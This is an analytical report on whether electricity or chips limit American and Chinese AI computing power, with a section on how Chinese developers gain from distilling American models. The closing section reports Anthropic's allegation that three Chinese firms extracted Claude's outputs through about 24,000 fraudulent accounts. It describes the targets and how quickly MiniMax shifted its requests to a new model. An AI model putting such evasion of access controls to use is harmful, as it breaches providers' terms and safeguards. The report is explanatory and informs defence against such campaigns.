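The largest Chinese sites are small because China is short of chips. People who think electricity will decide the contest argue that American developers have the opposite problem and can buy more chips than they can power. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt's Law”* calls power the significant binding constraint on AI progress.

Some American companies own chips that they cannot yet power. But the largest American sites have kept growing quickly, and American developers are also short of chips and memory.

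### Chips waiting in warehouses

Amazon is the best-documented case. In October 2026 Business Insider reported, citing internal emails, that Amazon was storing racks of Nvidia chips in warehouses because some of its American data centres did not have enough power to run them. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of racks with Nvidia's GB300 chips in August and about $3 billion in each later month. It used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre, but it now takes ownership of many of them earlier.

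It is unclear how many racks are idle at any one time, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Servers and networks for one gigawatt cost about $25 billion, so a month's racks, worth $3 billion, need about 120 megawatts. If every rack waited three months, 360 megawatts of equipment would be idle. Amazon already operates 13.9 gigawatts, according to 龙 in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, so this would be less than 3% of its capacity. It would still be a lot of computing power by Chinese standards. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 per chip, three months of racks would hold up to 225,000 chips, or about 560,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), several times the estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus.

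An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice". Amazon has to commit to a building two years ahead but orders servers only a few months ahead, according to an interview with its chief executive, Andy Jassy, summarised in 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). If a building falls behind schedule, its chips arrive before it is ready, so some waiting is hard to avoid.

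But Amazon's documents suggest that the problem extends beyond a few late buildings. 龙 reports that the company keeps a dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks transmission bottlenecks and grid capacity that Amazon could lose if a project misses a deadline. In 2023 its cloud division promised Jassy that the capacity shortage would end by 2027, but the division now expects demand to exceed capacity that year too.

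The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant described similar problems elsewhere, in an analysis that the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn summarised in October. A New Mexico site that Oracle is leasing ran into trouble over permits for a gas pipeline. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, had contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of data centres, mostly for OpenAI, but had started building very little of this and had none in operation. Across the country, developers had not begun work on half of the large projects announced in 2026.

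Electricity is only one cause of these delays. Bryant also lists local opposition, cautious lenders, and shortages of equipment and workers. But he cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data-centre developers will be short of about a third of the electricity needed in 2028 for the chips the bank expects to be sold. McKinsey's *Powering AI* also describes a short-term shortfall as likely.

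### Why power arrives late

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the United States is short of grid connections rather than energy. Before a large data centre or power plant can connect, the grid operator must study how it would change the flow of electricity and whether the network needs upgrades. There is now a long backlog of these studies. The median wait for a power plant to connect has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

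Data centres are built much faster than grid-connected power plants. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer that relies on a new grid-connected plant could therefore finish its data centre more than two years before the plant can power it. The wait could be longer if the site also needs a new transmission line, which takes four to eight years.

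Skilled workers are scarce too. Amazon is short of plumbers and electricians in West Texas, so it is paying to house them for the two or three years until a project is finished.

Some places have also temporarily banned new data centres. By August 2026 lawsuits were challenging such bans as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*. Amazon is spending $1 billion to win over towns that oppose its data centres, TechSpot reports. That is a large sum for the towns but less than 0.5% of the $220 billion Amazon plans to invest in 2026.

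State politics may matter more. In November 2026 the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the election for governor of Texas, where OpenAI has three of its Stargate sites, including Abilene. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) says the result adds uncertainty for new projects that grid connections and environmental reviews were already delaying. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, so any effect on construction is still to come.

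### The largest sites have kept growing

Power does not yet seem to be limiting the largest American training runs. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a power shortage should have slowed or stopped that growth.

| Date | Largest site | Estimated H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 |
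| February 2025 | SpaceX, Colossus 1, Tennessee | 200,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus, Ohio | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | SpaceX, Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 |

Colossus 2 slightly exceeds the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI had forecast for 2026, so the record for computing capacity at a single site rose on schedule, even if other sites were delayed.

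The power for these sites has grown too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the computing equipment could draw 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle, 946 megawatts at Colossus 2, and 824 megawatts at OpenAI's Abilene site. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so the order of the three sites is uncertain.

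Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for power at one site doubles every ten months. Over a year, the two trends come to:

computing capacity (3.3 times) = power (2.3 times) × computing per watt (1.4 times)

The last factor matches Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. The formula also shows how much American developers depend on new power. Without it, the record site's computing capacity could have grown only 1.4-fold a year, and only if its owner kept replacing the chips.

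Record sites are a biased sample because they exclude sites that cannot get power. OpenAI's total capacity better shows whether delays at other sites have held a developer back. OpenAI says this capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power quadrupled in each of those two years. So electricity did not stop OpenAI from growing very fast through 2025, although these figures end before the delays that Bryant describes.

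Current plans suggest that growth will slow. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's current size, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. Epoch AI counts planned sites only once construction has started, so a new project could still overtake Fairwater, but it would have to be built unusually fast. The plans alone do not show whether power, chips or money is causing the slower pace.

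Even that pace may be enough for the largest runs. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, forecast that the largest training run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. A single site would need to grow by about 80% in two years from Fairwater's planned 2028 size to reach 4 gigawatts. Developers could also split the run between sites.

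### Ways round the grid

Many developers generate their own electricity, usually from gas, to avoid waiting for the grid. Orders for on-site generators are piling up at Caterpillar and Bloom Energy, according to Wallstreetcn. But manufacturers cannot make gas turbines fast enough, and a private plant may still need a public permit for its pipeline, as Oracle's trouble in New Mexico shows.

A site can also connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain. Grid operators build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their capacity is unused the rest of the time. When demand peaks, a flexible data centre can run on batteries or its own generators, or pause some of its work. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report which found that about 100 gigawatts of new data centres could connect in the near term without new power plants or grid upgrades.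 By comparison, EPRI and Epoch AI thought all American AI might need 50 gigawatts or more by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. But the spare capacity is spread across the country, and a site like Fairwater needs more than two gigawatts in one place.

Companies can get more computing from the power they already have by replacing old chips, the research firm BloombergNEF suggests. Nvidia claims that its new Vera Rubin systems do ten times as much work per watt as its Blackwell systems, according to S&P Global. Each Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, about twice as much as a Blackwell, so an old building might hold fewer of them and need new cooling. Replacing chips also saves power at the expense of using more chips, so it works only for companies that can get them.

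Some developers are building in other countries. In June 2026 Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates would open with 250,000 H100e in December and grow to 2 million by January 2028. A site that Microsoft uses at Sines in Portugal was due to grow from 32,000 H100e to 470,000 by September 2027. These sites give American developers more computing capacity without using American electricity, but they depend on the cooperation of a foreign government and sometimes of the US government. CEPA reports that when the US government considered letting the Emirates import 500,000 or more Nvidia chips a year, officials concentrated on where the chips would be, who would run them and what conditions to attach.

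An on-site gas plant costs little compared with the rest of a data centre. A gigawatt of computing equipment needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts of supply once cooling and losses are included, so at an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, its plant would cost $3 billion to $3.5 billion. That would add 8 to 9% to Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion for a data centre of that size.

Electricity is also a small part of the cost of renting a chip. Renting an Nvidia B200 cost $6.01 an hour in October 2026, according to a price index cited by 龙. If the chip and its share of the site use 3 kilowatts, electricity at eight cents per kilowatt-hour costs 24 cents an hour, or 4% of the rent. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the owner another 24 cents an hour, while leaving the chip in a warehouse would lose the full $6.01 in rent.

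Electricity is cheap next to hardware, which is a strong reason to expect developers to pay for whatever power they can get. The low cost is also an important part of the case Epoch AI's researchers made in December 2025, when they argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Their argument is weakest on how soon developers can get power. An AI company can outbid other customers for a turbine, but if the factories are full, its bid doesn't increase the number of turbines made. Extra money also can't guarantee a permit.

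### Chips and memory are short too

The other half of the claim is that American developers have plenty of chips. They certainly get far more than Chinese developers do. NVIDIA took in $107.6 billion from data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. That was about nine times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in the whole year.

Demand has grown even faster than this supply. CEPA reports that TSMC, which makes the processors for nearly all leading AI models, warned in mid-2026 that its capacity remained tight, even while keeping investment near the top of a $52 billion to $56 billion range. CEPA also lists advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) among the bottlenecks. Because of the memory shortage, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's future Rubin Ultra to have only a quarter of the HBM first reported.

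Memory has also become more expensive. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward 2026) reported in July that higher prices for memory and other components were adding $20 billion, or 10%, to Amazon's planned spending for 2026, which would otherwise have been $200 billion. In the example above, an on-site gas plant would add slightly less than 10% to the cost of a data centre.

Ordinary processors are also scarce. In August, Amazon told its engineers to stop wasting them because AI agents had increased demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers*.

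The racks in Amazon's warehouses are therefore evidence of shortages of both chips and power. If Amazon could buy chips whenever it wanted, it would wait until its buildings had power and get newer ones. It pays early because it fears competitors will take the chips first. Power is the binding constraint today at the sites where its racks are waiting. At a site that gets power on schedule, Amazon might be short of chips if it had not bought them in advance.

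Rental prices cannot show whether the shortage of chips or the shortage of power is worse. The price of renting an Nvidia B200 rose about 40% between January and October, and even Nvidia's A100s, from 2020, still rent well. These prices show that too few chips are running, which could result from a lack of either chips or power.

### Which limit the companies name

| Company | Date | What it said was scarce | Source |
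|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | New generating capacity | Lehane |
| TSMC | Mid-2026 | Its own chipmaking capacity | CEPA |
| Amazon, to investors | July 2026 | Computing capacity, in 2026 and 2027 | Millward |
| Amazon, to its staff | September 2026 | Electricians and plumbers | 龙 |
| Nvidia | By October 2026 | Possibly land, power, buildings or capital | Wallstreetcn |

Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. OpenAI was asking the government for help with power. Nvidia was warning investors, and companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such warnings. But Nvidia has also acted on this risk by guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments so that SB Energy can build. Amazon's internal documents are the most convincing because the company did not write them to persuade the public.

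Money could also become a limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Amazon's investment already exceeded its cash from operations by $7.6 billion over the year to June. But in an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing power.

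### How much of the American lead is at stake

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If a third of all American chips had no electricity and every Chinese chip were running, the United States would still have almost five times as much. This exaggerates the effect of the power shortage Morgan Stanley forecasts, because the forecast applies to new chips, and most of the older ones already have power. American companies could also send some of the new chips to sites abroad.

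A shortage on that scale would affect the pace of American progress more than whether the United States stays ahead of China. A developer that could power only two-thirds of a year's new chips might have to delay its next large training run or take chips away from customers. But electricity would put China ahead only if the American shortage were much deeper than Morgan Stanley expects, or if China obtained several times as many chips.

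## Whether China can turn its electricity into computing power

China has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. All the AI chips that Chinese companies will make in 2026 need about 3 gigawatts, including cooling, while China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Much of that capacity produces power only part of the time, and much of it is far from the cities, but the chips need so little power that neither problem limits their use. Plentiful electricity lets Chinese developers run inefficient chips at a modest extra cost, but it does not increase the number of chips they have.

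### From generating capacity to usable power

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to Yew and Wen. It used more electricity than the European Union, Russia, India and Japan combined, as Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) reports.

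China's generating capacity rose by 16.1% in 2025 to 3,890 gigawatts, according to official data in Xinhua (2026), an increase of about 540 gigawatts. The government's energy plan aims for 5,400 gigawatts by 2030, according to OPIS's *China Maps 2030 Clean Energy Targets, Power Market Reforms*. The extra 1,500 gigawatts exceed the European Union's entire capacity, but adding them by 2030 would require an average of 300 gigawatts a year, well below the 2025 pace.

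Capacity is the most that power plants can produce at one moment. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Xinhua's *China unveils five-year plan for renewable energy development* (2026) gives 2030 targets of just over 2,800 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity and just over 4 trillion kWh of annual output. Running at full power all year, those plants would generate 24.5 trillion kWh, so planners still expect them to average only about 16% of capacity.

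The 430 gigawatts of wind and solar that China added in 2025 supply about 70 gigawatts on average. Demand is growing almost as fast. Hong Kong China News Agency's *2030年中國電力裝機規模將達54億千瓦* (2026) reports that the energy regulator expects demand to rise by about 600 billion kWh a year until 2030, or 68 gigawatts on average, and puts computing first among the causes. China is therefore building so much largely to meet growing demand from its own factories, cars and homes, as Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* also argues.

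| | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | 3,890 |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 540 |
| Wind and solar added in 2025 | 430 |
| Average output of that wind and solar | 70 |
| Expected growth in average demand, per year | 68 |
| Average use by all Chinese data centres, 2025 | 19 |
| Needed for all the AI chips China makes in 2026 | 3 |

The last row assumes 1.1 million H100-equivalents (H100e), each using 2.1 kilowatts, as at Huawei's Horinger campus, plus 30% for cooling and losses. China can easily supply a few gigawatts for AI, even if most of the new supply goes to other customers.

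China's data centres will need more electricity by 2030, but forecasts vary widely. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy cited by Reuters, expects them to use 479 billion kWh that year, while Li cites a projection of around 800 billion. The research firm Bernstein expects China's total consumption to reach 13.5 trillion kWh, so even the higher figure would be only about 6% of the total.

### Moving data centres to the power

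Much of China's best wind and sunshine is in the west and north, far from the eastern cities. Since 2021, a government programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute has encouraged companies to build data centres near the power. Training can move to Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou because it doesn't require instant responses, according to the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity*. Inference that needs quick answers stays in the east. The financial motive, according to Xie, is that carrying power from the western deserts to the eastern industrial belt can easily double its cost.

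Some data centres now get power directly from wind and solar farms. China's first large project of this kind started in May 2026 at Zhongwei, in Ningxia. It has 500 megawatts of solar panels, and its developers plan to add 1,500 megawatts of wind turbines. If the finished project ran at 16% of capacity on average, it would supply about 330 megawatts. The Horinger campus needs about 220 megawatts, including cooling, so Zhongwei could generate enough electricity over a year for a campus of that size. The campus would still need batteries or the public grid, because training runs continue through windless nights.

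Grid electricity is also cheaper in China, where industrial customers pay 30% less on average than American ones, according to Bank of America analysts cited by Reuters.

These advantages have not made Horinger, the best-documented Chinese site, grow faster than its American counterparts. *The Mirror Scarcity* suggests that a large Chinese company could in principle build a 100-megawatt training campus in Ulanqab within a year. But Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger shows 20 months between the start of land clearing in October 2023 and the first working building. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 16 months to reach the same stage, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Abilene had 824 megawatts of computing equipment after 29 months, while Horinger had 170 megawatts after 34 months.

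Satellite images cannot show why Horinger grew more slowly. A shortage of chips would explain it, but Huawei may also have had less money or fewer customers.

### Wasted sunshine, full power lines and coal

Western China cannot always use or export all the power it could generate. When demand is too low or transmission lines are full, grid operators tell wind and solar farms to produce less, which is called curtailment. According to Reuters, China lost 6.6% of its potential solar power this way in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier. Tibet lost 34%.

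If solar supplied half of the 2.3 trillion kWh that China got from wind and solar in 2025, and lost 6.6% throughout the year, the lost electricity would come to roughly 80 billion kWh. That is an average of 9 gigawatts, or three times what the AI chips China makes in 2026 need. But solar farms produce most of their surplus around midday, and a data centre that ran only then would leave its expensive chips idle for most of the day.

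Better long-distance lines would reduce the waste. S&P Global reports that China has 46 ultra-high-voltage lines and can send 370 gigawatts between provinces. Reuters reports a target of more than 420 gigawatts for west-to-east transmission by 2030. If both figures count the same lines, transmission capacity would grow by about 14% while wind and solar capacity grows by half. China Policy's *15th 5-year plan for renewables shifts focus from capacity to consumption* concludes that the challenge now is for grids and customers to absorb the extra output. Data centres in the west would help by using the power where it is generated.

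Steady power still comes mainly from coal. Thermal plants, most of which burn coal, produced 65% of the electricity from larger Chinese generating companies in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*. The government wants half of all electricity to come from non-fossil sources by 2030. But if demand grows as the regulator expects, the fossil half will be about 6.8 trillion kWh, more than the 6.3 trillion that thermal plants generated in 2025. S&P Global's *China targets 50% non-fossil power generation by 2030 in 15th Five-Year plan* (2026) reports that the energy plan also keeps coal as a backup. Keeping coal is bad for the climate, but it makes power more dependable for data centres, which run day and night.

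### Data centres with too little to do

The programme to move computing west set off a building boom. By 2023 China had 633 large data centres and 60 centres specialised for AI, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). Many of the new western sites were hard to use because their connections to the east were too slow for real-time services. Reuters' sources said in July 2025 that some data centres were using as little as 20% of their capacity.

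That figure describes the worst cases and is more than a year old. In the development zone around Horinger, about 76% of racks are in use, although a rack can be in use while its chips do little work.

Idle data centers are evidence that buildings and power connections are not China's main shortage. But a data center built for ordinary computing would need new chips, fast networks and more cooling before it could be used for a large frontier training run. Of these, good chips are the scarcest.

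*Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes how local governments are still competing for new projects. The coastal town of Shatian plans to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a computing park by 2030. At Horinger's cost of about $79,000 per H100e, that would buy 186,000 H100e, a fifth of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026. If many towns carry out such plans, there will not be enough chips for all of them.

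Other projects are much smaller than they sound. Jiashan county, near Shanghai, has opened a centre rated at 15,000 × 10^15 calculations per second, and local officials say it is faster than traditional American supercomputers. It has about 15,000 H100e if the rating is for 16-bit numbers, or half that if it is for 8-bit numbers. Horinger has at least five times as much computing power.

Bernstein expected that by 2028 Chinese factories would make more of the weaker chips used for inference than customers want. There is little sign of such a surplus so far, as the price of Huawei's inference chip, the 950PR, has been rising.

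Officials seem aware of the waste. The industry ministry issued guidelines on AI infrastructure in June 2026. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that China was moving from expanding computing capacity to improving its quality and efficiency (*China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*, 2026).

### A national network with a quota for Chinese chips

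Beijing also wants to connect its scattered data centres. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the state planning agency was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on AI data centres across the country, which would form a single network by 2028. The state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network. Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips.

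The plan was a draft known only from unnamed sources, but the government has publicly committed itself to the general idea. Its five-year energy plan of June 2026 covered AI's demand for electricity for the first time and called for closer coordination between power and computing, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). In September, China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reported that construction of the national computing network was speeding up.

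If the government spent the whole $295 billion on sites like Horinger, it would get about 3.7 million H100e of computing equipment, which would draw about 7.8 gigawatts. With cooling, the sites would need around 10 gigawatts, less than 1% of the generating capacity that China plans to add by 2030. But they would also need about 750,000 H100e of chips every year. 80% of that is 600,000 H100e, or two-thirds of Huawei's expected output in 2026.

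James (2026) also warns in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that limited local chip production could constrain the plan. A quota would guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers, which could help them finance new factories. In the short run, though, it would mostly change who gets the chips. If state telecoms companies bought most of Huawei's output, private developers such as DeepSeek would have to rent from them or go without.

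Connecting the sites would reduce idle capacity by letting customers' requests go to whichever site has free chips, but it would not turn the sites into one large training cluster.

### What weaker chips cost in electricity

The table compares a Huawei system with an Nvidia one to show how much extra power China needs to make up for weaker chips by running more of them. The speed and power figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the lower rows are calculated from them.

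| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (10^15 FLOP per second) | 180 | 300 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Power per 10^15 FLOP per second | 0.81 kW | 1.86 kW |
| **To match 100,000 H100s** | | |
| Systems | 550 | 330 |
| Chips | 39,600 | 127,000 |
| Power before cooling | 80 MW | 184 MW |

The Huawei cluster needs 2.3 times as much power as the Nvidia cluster, or about 105 megawatts more. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the ratio at 2.6. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and Abilene also give 2.6, although Epoch AI partly assumed the chips' efficiency. The ratio in actual training is probably higher. If the Huawei chips achieve 30% of their peak speed and the Nvidia chips 40%, it rises from 2.3 to about 3. For work limited by memory speed, such as generating answers, the hardware ratio is only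 1.8.

Adding 30% for cooling and losses raises the extra 105 megawatts to 136, or 1.2 billion kWh a year. If a Chinese site pays 30% less than an American site's eight cents per kWh, the extra electricity costs about $67 million a year. The cluster's 127,000 Ascend 910Cs cost about $2.1 billion at autumn 2026 prices, or $410 million a year over five years. The extra electricity adds about a sixth to the yearly cost of the chips, which a developer with no better chips would readily pay.

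China's lower electricity prices only partly offset the Huawei cluster's inefficiency. Its electricity bill would be about $118 million a year, compared with $73 million for the Nvidia cluster in the United States. The bills would be equal if Chinese electricity cost 57% less than American electricity. The Huawei cluster would have the lower bill at Xie's solar price of two cents per kWh, but solar power alone cannot run it at night.

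The extra power that less efficient chips need is very small for China as a whole. If all the AI chips China makes in 2026 were as efficient as the ones at Abilene, they would use about 1.8 gigawatts less, including cooling. In 2025, China built enough wind and solar farms every ten days, on average, to supply about that much.

China could power a very large number of inefficient chips, but spare electricity doesn't increase Huawei's chip output. Running 23 million H100 equivalents, as much as Nvidia will produce in 2026, would take about 63 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency. The wind and solar farms China builds in a single year generate slightly more than that on average.

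China's disadvantage in energy efficiency is likely to grow. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia claims its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. If that held for training and Huawei's chips did not improve, US sites would go from doing 2.6 times as much work per megawatt as Chinese sites to doing 14 times as much.

Huawei's next chip may not improve energy efficiency at first. Epoch AI's forecast for a Horinger building due in 2028 implies 3.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with 2.1 at the site now. The Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects there each use slightly more power than the older 910Cs but have a lower rated speed.

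### When electricity would start to matter

Power would start to limit AI training in China if chips arrived faster than the grid could supply electricity to the data centers that house them. That could happen at one site long before it happened across the country.

One report, which Epoch AI describes as unconfirmed, says the Horinger campus could eventually have 50 buildings. If each resembled the first four, the campus would need about 3.5 gigawatts with cooling, several times the average combined demand of Ulanqab's data centres. The local grid might struggle to supply that much. But the buildings would hold about 1.3 million H100e, one and a half times Huawei's output in 2026. Unless Huawei's production grew a great deal, the supply of chips would limit the campus before the supply of electricity did.

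A national electricity shortage would require far more chips than China can make now. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies process 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year. At Horinger's present efficiency, those chips would need 33 to 49 gigawatts, including cooling. That is half to three-quarters of the yearly growth in demand that the regulator expects across the whole economy. Wood Mackenzie's forecast implies that all Chinese data centres together will add roughly as much between 2025 and 2030.

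Even China would struggle to find that much power every year, so the efficiency of Huawei's chips would matter a great deal. At 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, the same chips would need 56 to 84 gigawatts. If Huawei instead cut power use per H100e to half of Horinger's present figure, the chips would need 16 to 25 gigawatts.

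## What Chinese developers gain by learning from American models

Chinese developers can save computing power by learning from models that American companies have already developed. One way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Another is fast-following, which means rebuilding a method that another company has shown to work, without repeating the failed experiments. Epoch AI thinks distillation saves more than fast-following, enough to make a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but not to remove it.

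### How distillation works

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many questions and a "student" model learns to produce similar answers. In the strict sense, the student also learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word. A rival with ordinary customer access usually sees only the finished text, but that is enough to learn from. Worked solutions are the most valuable text, because they show the student how to reach an answer it might otherwise need thousands of attempts to find. The teacher can also grade the student's work or write new problems for it.

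AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an early example. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

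### How much compute it saves

In the clearest public test, DeepSeek used its own R1 as the teacher and Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models as students. The students were trained on 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Training compute (FLOP) |
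|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 0.2 × 10^24 |

The scores and R1's compute come from Epoch AI. The estimates of the students' compute assume six operations per parameter per token and 18 trillion training tokens for each model, the same number as for the 72-billion-parameter version. Nearly all of that compute went into Alibaba's original training. Distillation on 4 billion tokens from R1 added only about 0.02%, but it required a model that had already been fully trained.

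The gain from distillation depends heavily on the test. Without distillation, a model would need several times as much compute in its main training stage to reach the same GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same MATH scores. A likely reason is that mathematics problems mostly require a way of reasoning, which a student model can learn from examples, while GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, and 4 billion tokens add little of that.

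The smallest model distilled from R1 reaches most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model could match a teacher model a hundred times larger across a broad range of tasks.

Evidence from broader sets of tests points to smaller savings in compute. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the compute. But distillation was only one part of Olmo's training method, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as the upper limit on distillation's contribution.

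OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, are another example. Their speed suggests they have several times fewer parameters, yet when people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, they preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. The mini models do much worse on some other tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Based on this evidence, Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. For example, if distillation cut the compute a follower needs to a third, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform as if it had three-tenths.

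DeepSeek's researchers seem to expect a similar or slightly smaller effect. In October 2026 they estimated internally that they were three to six months behind the best American models and would be nine months behind if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Distillation would then be worth three to six months. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used for frontier runs grows 1.5 to 2.2 times in that period. Distillation would save somewhat more compute than this, because training methods also improve over those months.

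### Rebuilding what others have shown to work

A fast follower can learn from publications, rumours and new employees, or just from the news that something is possible, without access to the leader's model. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Several other companies, including DeepSeek, released their own within months, and some of these took several times less compute to train.

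A case from biology shows what followers can do with little information. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a competition in predicting the shapes of proteins, but DeepMind released only an outline of its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI calculates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train, but thinks AlphaFold 2 was probably still more efficient. The academics therefore benefited mainly from having less work to do to find the approach, rather than from training the model more efficiently.

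Developers spend most of their money working out what to build. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so a follower that knew exactly what to build could in theory save the other nine-tenths. In practice, Z.ai and MiniMax still had to experiment a great deal. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's larger share for final runs is consistent with Anthropic's claim that MiniMax distilled Claude on a large scale.

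Fast-following also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders kept improving their models.

Developers in the lead also borrow from those behind them. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. Research on other industries also suggests that spillovers between companies are useful but limited. In one study cited by Epoch AI, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%.

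### What Anthropic says Chinese developers did

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

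The requests focused on coding, using software tools, and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic says it traced them through network addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

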